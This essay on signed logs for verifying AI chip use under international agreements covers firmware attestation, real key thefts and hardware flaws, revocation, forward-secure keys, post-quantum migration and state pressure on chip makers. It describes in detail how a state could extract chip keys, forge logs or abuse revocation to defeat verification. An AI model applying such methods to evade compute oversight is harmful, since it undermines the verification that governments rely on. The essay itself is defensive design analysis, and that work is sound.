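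To address this, Baker and colleagues propose using a microscope to examine the memory that stores the firmware, preferably only the memory for the first program in the boot sequence. They still expect attestation to catch less sophisticated malicious firmware.

An honest report has a shorter shelf life than a log needs. A Prover could pass the check and then restart the chip with different firmware, particularly since hardware often has an option to turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues list several defences:

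- An update could remove the option to turn secure boot off, although makers who tried this in the past left exploitable flaws.
- A hardware counter could go up by one for every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware. At two billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would take about 290 years to overflow.
- The Verifier could demand attestation at random moments, with a short deadline. This may be impossible if the data centre has no outside connection.
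- Electricity meters outside the chip could confirm that it ran without interruption.

### The AMD microcode flaw

Firmware signing works only if the chip checks signatures correctly. In early 2025, AMD and Google disclosed that many AMD processors did not. The flaw affected microcode, low-level instructions inside a processor that the maker can patch after sale. Without stealing AMD's key, Google's researchers loaded patches that AMD had not signed and falsified signatures for patches of their choice, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

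News of the vulnerability came out early, on 21 January, when the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy pointed out that a page on the website of the computer maker Asus already mentioned a fix, as TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* recounts. AMD published bulletins on 3 February and 5 March, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD SB-7033 CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. In April, AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected processors, including both server and consumer models, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reported.

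An attacker could use malicious microcode to read or alter the contents of virtual machines that AMD's processors were supposed to protect. AMD said it had received no reports of such attacks. The attacker needed administrator access to the machine, which stops most criminals but not a Prover, which administers its own servers.

A flaw in an ordinary processor matters for AI chips because the H100's protected mode requires a protected virtual machine on the host. Gu and colleagues tested their H100s in a server with AMD EPYC 9634 processors, which belong to one of the affected series. A logging system that kept its signing key in a protected virtual machine, as *KNOX* does, would have been exposed on an unpatched AMD server.

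AMD could fix the flaw only because it was able to change the firmware on processors already in use. Otherwise, their owners would have had to live with the flaw or replace the hardware. According to AMD's bulletin, the company delivered fixes for four generations of server processors to computer makers in mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before the bulletin was published. The bulletin gave April 2025 as the target for the newest server line. Customers could check the attestation report to confirm that a machine had the fix.

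### The stolen NVIDIA certificates

Three years earlier, thieves did steal signing keys, though for a different kind of software. Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* reported NVIDIA's confirmation that an intruder had broken into its systems on 23 February 2022 and taken employee credentials and proprietary information. The hacking group Lapsus$ then published about 20 gigabytes of files. They included two code-signing certificates, valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The leak mattered because it also included the private keys, since certificates themselves are public.

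Anyone with these keys could sign Windows drivers and other programs in NVIDIA's name. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reported that within days researchers had found signed malware, including tools for controlling other people's computers. Both certificates had expired, but Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* made an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that older hardware would keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that all the malware seen in use carried the certificate that had expired in 2014. Reports differ on whether the other certificate also qualified for the exception.

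The stolen keys almost certainly could not sign firmware that an NVIDIA GPU would run, nor could they sign attestation reports or device certificates. The GPU checks its firmware against NVIDIA's firmware keys, whether or not Windows trusts the driver, and attestation reports and device certificates use other keys. This conclusion is inferred from the separation between the checks, because NVIDIA's statement did not list every key the thieves might have taken. On an H100, the FSP would reject firmware altered by a malicious driver, even if the driver had a valid Windows signature. The driver could still withhold the firmware and so stop the GPU from starting properly.

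The certificate's expiry date gave little protection because Windows did not enforce it. The certificate has since been revoked, according to Sophos' *signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, but Microsoft kept trusting old certificates of this type for years. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that Microsoft would end this trust with the April 2026 update, four years after the theft. After the update, a Windows 11 computer monitors its drivers for at least 100 hours and three restarts before it enforces the new rule, and it does not enforce the rule while it relies on a driver that the rule would block.

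*The Windows Driver Policy* requires new drivers to go through Microsoft's own testing and signing process. The driver's maker still writes the code but can no longer give final approval alone. States could similarly require that someone other than an AI chip's maker also approve its firmware.

### Revoking the maker's authority

Baker and colleagues consider a Verifier that distrusts the company that designed the chip and normally signs its updates. They conclude that the Verifier needs a secure way to revoke the company's signing key, and note that cryptographic systems commonly support revocation.

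On a chip with secure boot, revocation has an awkward side effect. If the boot ROM stops accepting the maker's key, it also rejects the honest firmware that the maker signed earlier, and the chip will not start again. The states would therefore have to appoint a successor before revoking the key. They could do this as follows:

1. The states choose a firmware version that they have all reviewed.
2. The new signing authority signs that version.
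3. Inspectors write the new authority's public key into permanent memory on the chip.
4. They blow a fuse that marks the maker's key as invalid.
5. They restart the chip and confirm that it runs the approved version and rejects one that only the maker has signed.

The chip's designer has to build any requirement for extra signatures into the silicon, because if it existed only in updatable firmware, the maker could sign an update that removes it. NVIDIA has not published enough about the H100 to show whether its boot ROM could accept a new signing authority. The maker of any chip might also have hidden a second key in the circuit, which only an examination of the hardware could reveal.

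For chips whose firmware-signing authority cannot be changed, the states could control the list of reference measurements instead. NVIDIA would still sign H100 firmware, but the states would accept logs only from versions they had all approved. NVIDIA could still produce a malicious update, but an accurate attestation report would show a measurement that is not on the list. Like any check against such a list, this method fails if the report is false.

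### Freezing the firmware

The states could also give nobody the authority to update the firmware. Once they had reviewed a version, the chip would accept no further updates, so neither the maker nor any government could change what it recorded. No state could hold up the others with a veto, because there would be no more updates to approve.

Freezing firmware makes its flaws permanent. Baker and colleagues mention a boot ROM flaw in Apple devices that no update could repair. If frozen logging firmware had a flaw like AMD's, every Prover who learned of it could write its own log, and the Verifier's only remedy would be to stop accepting logs from those chips. Freezing is more plausible for a few thousand lines of code with a proof of correctness than for the whole firmware of a GPU.

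Aarne and Petrie discuss a design in which owners install new firmware only if they want it, so in practice the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would not have to fear surprise restrictions, but a Prover who benefits from a flaw would never install the patch.

Allowing owners to go back to earlier versions would be worse, because a Prover could attest to the newest version and then reinstall an old one with a known weakness. Even if the chip blocks reinstalling old versions, a state can still delay its own update until its rivals have installed theirs, and exploit the old version while it waits.

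### Approval by several states

Aarne and Petrie prefer updates that several states must sign. They write about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, a proposed class of devices in which a separate processor checks what an AI chip does and can enforce rules. The factory would load the public keys of the approvers, probably major states or blocs, into each device during assembly. The device would accept an update only if all the approvers had signed it.

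Neither the maker nor any approver could then alter the log alone, but any approver could block a change. Aarne and Petrie observe that the most risk-tolerant approver would in effect decide how strict the rules are. For a log, the most secretive approver would decide how much the chips record.

Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, in which an update needs k of n votes. A state can block an update alone only if it has more than n − k votes. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three cannot block it. The majority could then pass an update that slows down a type of chip used mainly by that state. They therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which leads back to unanimous approval. Smaller states could share one seat as a bloc.

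Joint approval conflicts with fast repairs. Suppose Google had reported the AMD flaw to a board of five rival states. Each state's reviewers would have had to understand the flaw to approve the fix responsibly, and each state's intelligence agency might have wanted to exploit it before the fix arrived. A public list of source code has the same drawback, because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw. A short review deadline would give attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but it would also give reviewers less time to find a backdoor hidden in the patch. The states could reduce the conflict by agreeing beforehand that an emergency patch may change only a small part of the code and may not change what the log records.

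### Expiry dates and a fallback version

A patch is useful only if owners install it. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, every firmware version therefore has an expiry date, which a clock on the device enforces. They suggest a lifetime of about three months, or one month for the earliest versions, which are likely to have more bugs. After that, the device locks unless its owner has installed a new version. An owner could keep using a flawed version for about three months at most, but the approvers would have to agree on a new one about four times a year.

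The veto then becomes much more powerful, because an approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then block the next update and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

To prevent this, they let a smaller group of approvers extend the life of the current version. It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, a state can agree to a stricter version in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centres. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, no state can do this alone, but two states acting together can refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

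Attestation would reveal chips still running the old version, unless their owner claimed they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that an approver could not secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

States could lower the stakes by agreeing in advance on a fallback version with restrictive rules. When the current version expires, a device would switch to the fallback instead of locking. The fallback would always allow small computations, a guarantee that Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. States might then accept majority voting more readily, because a state that lost a vote could keep many of its chips in limited use. A major power would still be unlikely to accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research. Aarne and Petrie also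 consider a fallback very hard to build into early devices.

Chips that only keep a log could continue computing and recording after their firmware version expired, marking each new entry as produced by expired firmware. The Verifier would then decide whether to accept those entries, ask for an inspection or treat the lapse as a breach. A veto would therefore lead to a dispute over evidence instead of shutting down a data centre.

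In either design, the fallback version needs to be almost free of flaws. It would be difficult to patch later, and an owner who found a weakness in it could make the chip fall back to that version by letting the current one expire.

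## Stolen keys, revocation and the value of older logs

A Prover that cannot get false firmware approved can try to copy the signing key out of its own chips. It has the chips in its building for years, can practise on as many spares as it can afford, and can report any chip it ruins as an ordinary hardware failure.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many chips it covers and what evidence the Verifier already held when the key was stolen.

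### Keys that researchers have extracted

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in *TEE.fail* a physical attack on trusted execution environments in the newest server processors from Intel and AMD. These environments are protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The researchers put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000 for a comparable set-up. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a Prover has both.

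| Target | What the researchers obtained | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, 5th generation (SGX and TDX) | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Sign false attestation reports for software running without protection |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine | Sign in that program's name |
| NVIDIA's GPU protection | No NVIDIA key, but the use of another computer's GPU attestation | Run GPU work unprotected while passing NVIDIA's check |
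| Secret, a blockchain network | One node's private key, and through it a master key that all nodes share | Read the whole network's confidential data |

The Intel machine was fully patched, and Intel's status for it was "UpToDate". On the AMD machine, the researchers had switched on AMD's newest defence against this family of attacks. The AMD result is directly relevant to logging systems such as *KNOX*, which keep their signing key in a protected virtual machine.

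*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as defeating the latest protections of all three chipmakers. For NVIDIA this is true only in a narrower sense, because the researchers did not extract a GPU's fused key. They forged the processor's report, which should have tied the GPU to the machine doing the work, and then presented a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. A Verifier with a table of every GPU's public key can limit this by demanding a separate log from each GPU. The borrowed GPU's log would then have to cover how that GPU spent its own time, and the log for the GPU that did the hidden work would be missing.

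AMD said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel said its earlier statement to the same effect still applied, according to The Hacker News, which also found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild. Both companies designed these protections for data centres whose operator keeps intruders away from the hardware, but Chuang and colleagues observe that many customers adopt them to avoid having to trust the operator. A Verifier checking a rival state would use them for the same reason.

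In a poster for a 2026 security conference, Chuang and colleagues report no fix for processors already in use, and they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the part of the processor at fault. Some operators have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only listed processors in buildings they consider secure. The Prover owns the building where the chips sign their logs, so a location check would help only if the Verifier also had guards, seals or tamper-proof enclosures there.

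A few weeks before this attack, researchers had published two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, on servers with older memory. A timeline from Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists Downfall and CacheWarp in 2023 and TDXdown and Heckler in 2024, all against the same Intel and AMD protections. A log that has to last for years should therefore remain useful after some of its keys leak.

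### How far one stolen key reaches

Someone who steals a website's key can impersonate that site, while someone who steals an intermediate authority's key can issue certificates for any site. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cites a private-key failure at the certificate authority eMudhra to demonstrate the second danger. The certificates of AI chips form a similar hierarchy.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What a table of public keys kept by the states would change |
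|---|---|---|
| One chip's device identity key | That chip's log, under any firmware version | Nothing, since the copy matches the table |
| A secret shared by a whole cluster | The log of every chip in the cluster | Nothing, for the same reason |
| One facility's certifying key | Logs for chips that do not exist | The imaginary chips are missing from the table |
| The maker's root key | Whole families of false authorities and devices | Chip identities stay safe, but firmware lists and revocation answers under the same root do not |

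The Secret network shows why no two chips should share a key. Its nodes shared a master key, which was convenient for the operators, but one compromised node exposed everyone on the network. If each chip has its own key, a Prover that wants to hide a large training run has to extract thousands of keys.

Extracting the keys of many chips may or may not be expensive. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a Trusted Platform Module costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If the figure for an AI chip were $20,000, the keys of 5,000 chips would cost $100 million. But much of the expense is in developing the method, and a Prover can reuse its method and equipment on the next chip. If the cost per chip fell to $1,000, the same keys would cost $5 million, which a state or a large AI company could easily pay.

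### A key stolen halfway through the year

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips keeps a log for 365 days and each chip writes one entry an hour. Each chip writes 8,760 entries, and the cluster writes 87.6 million. At noon on day 183, halfway through the year, the Prover copies the signing key of chip 4,217.

#### Plain signatures

If the Verifier collects the log only at the end of the year, the Prover can forge all 8,760 entries, including the 4,380 that the chip wrote before the key was stolen. A signature does not show when the signer made it, so a forger with the key can backdate entries and rebuild the hash chain.

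#### Daily hashes in the Verifier's hands

Suppose that every midnight the Prover arranges the cluster's 240,000 new entries in a hash tree and sends the Verifier the root. A root is 32 bytes, so a year of them takes less than 12 kilobytes. The entries can stay with the Prover. To show later that an entry was in the tree for day 90, the Prover supplies the entry and 18 hashes totaling 576 bytes.

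On day 183, the Verifier already has the roots for the first 182 days. The Prover can sign a new version of day 90, but it will not match that day's root. The theft therefore allows forgery only of day 183, whose root the Prover has not yet sent, and the days after it. Those 183 days contain 183 × 24 = 4,392 entries.

The Verifier should sign a receipt for each root, and both sides should deposit copies with other states. Otherwise a dishonest Verifier could replace the root for day 90 and accuse an honest Prover of changing its records.

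#### Keys that the chip replaces and erases

The chip can also protect its older entries without contacting anyone. It starts with a secret seed s₁, and each day it computes

(skₐ, pkₐ) = KeyGen(sₐ) and sₐ₊₁ = F(sₐ)

where a is the number of the day and F is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. At midnight the chip computes the next seed and erases the old seed and signing key. The Verifier receives a list of all 365 public keys, or a single hash that fixes the list, before the log begins. Cryptographers call such a scheme forward-secure.

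Someone who copies s₁₈₃ can compute the keys for day 183 and every later day, but not the key for day 182. They can therefore forge the same 4,392 entries as with daily hashes. This scheme suits a data centre that has no outside connection, but the protection depends on the chip erasing the old seeds.

An H100 could not protect its older logs by deriving daily keys from its fused secret, because a thief who read the fuses could recompute every earlier key. Storing the seed for the daily keys outside the chip, encrypted with the fused secret, would also fail, because the Prover could save each day's copy and decrypt them all after reading the fuses. The seed has to be in rewritable memory inside the chip, where the Prover can neither read it nor restore an earlier value.

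| Protection | Entries of chip 4,217 that the Prover can forge | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signatures | 8,760, the whole year | Nobody ever copying the key |
| Daily hashes | 4,392, from day 183 on | Delivery every day, with receipts |
| Daily keys | 4,392, from day 183 on | Genuine erasure inside the chip |

An outsider who copied the key once would be easier to shut out. The chip could generate a new random key pair every midnight, sign the new public key with the old private key, and send it to the Verifier. The thief's copy would be useless for signing the next day's entries. If the thief also tried to register a replacement key, the Verifier would see two successors for one chip and could ask for an inspection. Daily key changes do not stop a dishonest Prover, which controls the connection and can register its own key in place of the chip's.

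#### What the Verifier has lost

Chip 4,217's half-year is one twenty-thousandth of the cluster's annual computing capacity, so the Verifier can accept its loss. The loss would be far more serious if the Prover's method worked on every chip. Plain signatures would then leave the Verifier with no reliable entries. With daily hashes or daily keys, the Prover could forge 43.9 million entries, but those from the first 182 days would still be reliable.

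The Verifier rarely knows the date of a theft. If it learns only that the theft happened between day 90 and day 183, it has to doubt all 6,624 entries from day 90 on for each affected chip. A Prover that had extracted the key before the log began could have forged all 8,760 entries and delivered every hash on time.

Even then, daily hashes commit the Prover each evening to an account of what its chips did that day. If the Verifier asks in October about a suspicious week in March, the Prover cannot make up an answer to fit what the Verifier has learned since.

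### Revocation and who controls it

Once the parties discover a theft, they need to stop accepting the stolen key. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a revocation service that lets customers send a certificate's details and get back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The documentation's sample answer is dated 11 September 2024 and is valid for one day.

Such a service suits a cloud customer who wants to know whether to trust a machine now, but a Verifier examining last year's log needs to know whether the certificate was good at the time. The Prover could request an answer every day and include it in that day's hash tree. If NVIDIA later revoked the certificate, both sides could still show that NVIDIA had called it good on day 90. That answer would mean only that nobody had revoked the certificate by then, since the service also answers "good" when a key has been stolen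 and nobody has discovered the theft.

Whoever runs the revocation service can use it against a rival. Suppose China submits honest logs from 10,000 H100s and the US government orders NVIDIA to revoke the chips' certificates. The signatures would still match the public keys, but a Verifier that followed the service would reject every entry, and China would have no other signed record to offer. If the service answered "unknown" or stopped replying, the effect could be much the same and would be easier to explain as a technical fault. NVIDIA could also protect a friendly Prover by not revoking a key that it knew someone had copied.

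Each request also identifies a certificate, so NVIDIA can see which certificates customers are checking and when. A state might not want a foreign company to have that information about its inspections.

The Prover can abuse revocation too, by reporting a false theft to disown an incriminating entry. States could reduce these abuses by recording revocations in their own tables of public keys and agreeing on rules such as these:

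- Every revocation carries a date. Entries remain acceptable if the Verifier received their hash before that date, unless an inspection shows an earlier theft.
- Whoever requests a revocation gives a reason, and inspectors examine the chip within a fixed time.
- If the Prover reports a theft, the Verifier counts the chip's full capacity since the theft as possible forbidden training.
- If the Verifier alleges a theft, the chip's capacity does not count against the Prover until inspectors have confirmed it.

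The rule on capacity removes most of the benefit of a false report. A Prover that disowned 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for half a year would have 5 per cent of its annual capacity counted against it. The rule on allegations prevents a Verifier from using up the Prover's allowance simply by declaring the Prover's keys stolen.

### When the signature algorithm itself weakens

A thief who can calculate a private key from the public key does not need access to the chip. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d and the public key is a point Q on a curve, with

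Q = dG

where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. Calculating Q from d is easy, and nobody has published a practical way to get back from Q to d on the standard curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it. The states' tables of public keys would then give an attacker everything needed to sign for every chip in them, and the attacker could also date the forgeries to years before the break.

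Hash functions resist quantum computers much better. If the Verifier received a log's daily hashes in 2026, it could still detect changes to the entries in 2040, even if anyone could forge the signatures by then. Handing over hashes early therefore protects older logs against stolen keys and mathematical progress, and it takes almost no effort.

The certificates in NVIDIA's sample revocation response belong to services for GH100, the silicon in the H100, and use P-384, a standard elliptic curve with 384-bit keys. The chip's own identity key probably uses P-384 too. Intel's attestation keys for SGX and TDX use the smaller curve P-256. Garrett notes that most Trusted Platform Modules more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, an older type of signature.

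#### The warnings of December 2026

The choice of curve became pressing on 2 December 2026, when US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Cryptographers expect post-quantum algorithms to withstand quantum computers.

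The following day, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the same transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for an urgent re-evaluation of the projections behind current plans, because AI is providing increasingly capable analytic tools. Six weeks earlier, the agency had approved the report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the existing standards that quantum computers threaten and the ones that should replace them.

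The agencies did not name a weakened algorithm. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. The NSA told operators to look for these curves but still allowed P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) replies that the NSA's earlier rules already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the NSA could have issued the same list without any new attack.

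Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) provides further evidence. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, but it will still accept those that use RSA-2048. Cryptographers had rated P-256 as the stronger of the two, so Garrett takes this as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker. Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had also heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but did not know the details. Martin adds that Google may just be following the NSA, whose guidance allows RSA-2048 for older systems. The public evidence is enough reason to avoid P-256 in a new design, but it does not show what resources an attack would require.

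A costly attack on P-256 would matter for a signed log mainly because it would let an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service that has never been near the server, forge a violation in the Prover's name. A Prover that can extract a key from its own server for $1,000 would gain little from the attack. The NSA still accepts P-384 certificates like the H100's for now, though a large quantum computer would break them as well.

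### Replacing the keys in the hardware

Software cannot rewrite a key fused into a chip, though it can switch a website to a new algorithm. In guidance summarised in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the NSA warns that hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and tells operators to plan for replacing equipment where necessary.

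A firmware update could still help chips already in service. The firmware would generate a second key pair, for ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The chip would sign the new public key with its old device identity key, and the states would enter the new key in their tables while elliptic-curve signatures were still reliable. From then on the Verifier could ignore the old key.

This has two weaknesses. First, if the fused secret is itself the elliptic-curve private key, anyone who later calculates it from the public key also learns every key that the firmware derived from it, including the new one. A chip avoids this if it derives the elliptic-curve key from the fused secret with a one-way function. The second weakness is harder to avoid because no update can change the boot ROM. If the boot ROM can check only elliptic-curve or RSA signatures on firmware, an attacker who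 breaks the algorithm it uses can sign firmware that the chip will accept.

Complete protection therefore needs new chips, and some makers already sell them. In September 2026, *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) described the first general-purpose family of FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure) with a post-quantum root of trust in hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For the wider federal transition, Otto gives a deadline of 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with the most important systems changing their digital signatures by 2031.

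Replacing AI chips could easily take that long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a redesign would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old chips, so one that began in December 2026 would do so between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

The larger signatures are not a serious obstacle. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. Signing all 87.6 million entries in the example would add about 405 gigabytes to the log. If each chip instead signed one hash of its entries a day, the signatures would take up about 17 gigabytes.

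Choosing an algorithm that will last as long as the chip is harder. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had recovered usable signing keys from two HAWK-256 test public keys in a few hours on one server. HAWK was only a candidate for a NIST standard, so no product was at risk, but a maker that had already built it into its chips would have had to replace them.

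ML-DSA is much safer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results before publication, examines a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem that ML-DSA relies on. Against ML-DSA as standardized, the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. CIRG still expects the attack to improve. It recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly.

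A logging chip could follow the first recommendation by signing each daily hash with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, whose security depends on a hash function like the one the log already needs. A forger who had only public keys would have to break both schemes. Hash-based signatures can be tens of kilobytes long, which is acceptable once a day.

The second recommendation is awkward for rival states. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without losing security or interrupting operations. On an AI chip, whoever can approve a new signature algorithm could also approve a weak one. The states would need to approve any change of algorithm jointly, at least as strictly as other firmware updates, even when a newly discovered attack left them little time to agree.

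## Government power over chip makers

China's concern is that the US government could make NVIDIA falsify a Chinese log, or could falsify one from inside NVIDIA without the company knowing. NVIDIA would gain little by falsifying a log on its own initiative. A cautious Chinese official would therefore treat NVIDIA and the US government as one actor, and an American official has similar reasons to treat Huawei and the Chinese government as one.

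Companies often argue with their governments, but an outsider sees only the public part of the relationship. Governments have gained influence over makers of security products by owning them, going to court, planting weaknesses in their products and controlling their sales. Some of this stayed secret for decades.

### Ownership: Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher equipment to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from classified agency histories, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the algorithms in many of its machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

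The ownership and the rigging of the machines are well established. It is less clear how much particular decisions in Washington or Bonn depended on the intercepted messages. Customers had the machines in their own buildings and could test them freely, and most of the company's employees did not know who owned it. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they correctly suspected a Western connection, though they could not prove it at the time.

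A hidden owner is much less plausible at NVIDIA, because its shares trade publicly. Governments can also buy shares openly. In August 2025, the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, whose processors sign their own attestation reports. The stake is not evidence that the government has access to Intel's keys.

### Legal compulsion: Apple

In February 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it accepted only software signed by Apple. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of its software without the erase function or the delays between guesses, and to restrict it to that one phone. The judge issued the order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their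 work.

Apple refused and challenged the order. The government dropped the case in March, after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the law could force a company to sign software. Another judge, in New York, had rejected a similar request in a drug case.

The Apple case shows that the US government will ask a maker to sign altered software, but it did not settle whether the maker must comply. The equivalent for a logging chip would be an order to sign firmware that falsifies log entries. Apple could fight its order because the order was public, but a rival state would worry most about a secret order that the company chose not to fight.

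### Covert insertion: Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA helped to design and NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. If s is the generator's secret internal number, each step computes

s′ = x(sP) and r = x(s′Q)

where x takes the horizontal coordinate of a point, s′ is the next secret number and r, minus its first 16 bits, is the output. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = dQ for a secret number d. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point s′Q. Multiplying it by d gives

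d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

and the horizontal coordinate of s′P is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right, and every later "random" number is then predictable.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007. Suspicion of the NSA grew in 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents about its efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

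The trapdoor is mathematically possible. The evidence strongly suggests that the NSA knew d, but this remains an inference because nobody has published the number or shown the agency using it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of the generator, which shows that someone else can take over a hidden weakness.

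A logging chip with such a generator could leak its signing key even while signing correct logs. Ordinary elliptic-curve signatures use a fresh secret random number each time, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signing key from the signature. With d and enough of the chip's public output, the maker could do this without storing any keys or visiting the data centre.

### Commercial dependence: export licences

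The US government also decides which chips NVIDIA may sell abroad. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that NVIDIA expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments, and that AMD expected a charge of up to about $800 million on its own products. In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*.

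A government with this much control over a company's revenue may not need to issue an order to get what it wants. NVIDIA's dependence on the government is public, and the company changes its compliance programmes in response. It is much less clear that NVIDIA would forge a log to keep a licence. If the forgery came out, foreign customers would have good reason to stop buying, and the company would lose the sales the licence was meant to protect.

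### How separate NVIDIA is from its government

NVIDIA does criticize the US government in public. In January 2025 it called the outgoing Biden administration's export rules a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’* reported. In March 2026 its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed a bill on tracking exported chips and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

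NVIDIA's representatives were more accommodating in private. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, recalled them reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster added that they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. A company can properly give a lawmaker technical advice, but to a rival state this is a small example of the company being closer to its government in private than in public.

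NVIDIA has since made that relationship more public. On 30 November 2026, it announced a new vice president for global intelligence and national security, who reports to the chief executive. The vice president's team, whose members have held government positions, will engage with the intelligence community. NVIDIA's board had already set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, which the company announced separately.

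NVIDIA and the US government are separate and have different interests. This makes a successful conspiracy less likely, since more people would have to keep the secret and the company would have a lot to lose. It is still possible, though, and Crypto AG kept its secret for half a century. A Verifier or Prover that relies on a foreign maker's keys should assume that the maker's government can use them, and treat the maker's independence as extra protection.

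### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. It told the company to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

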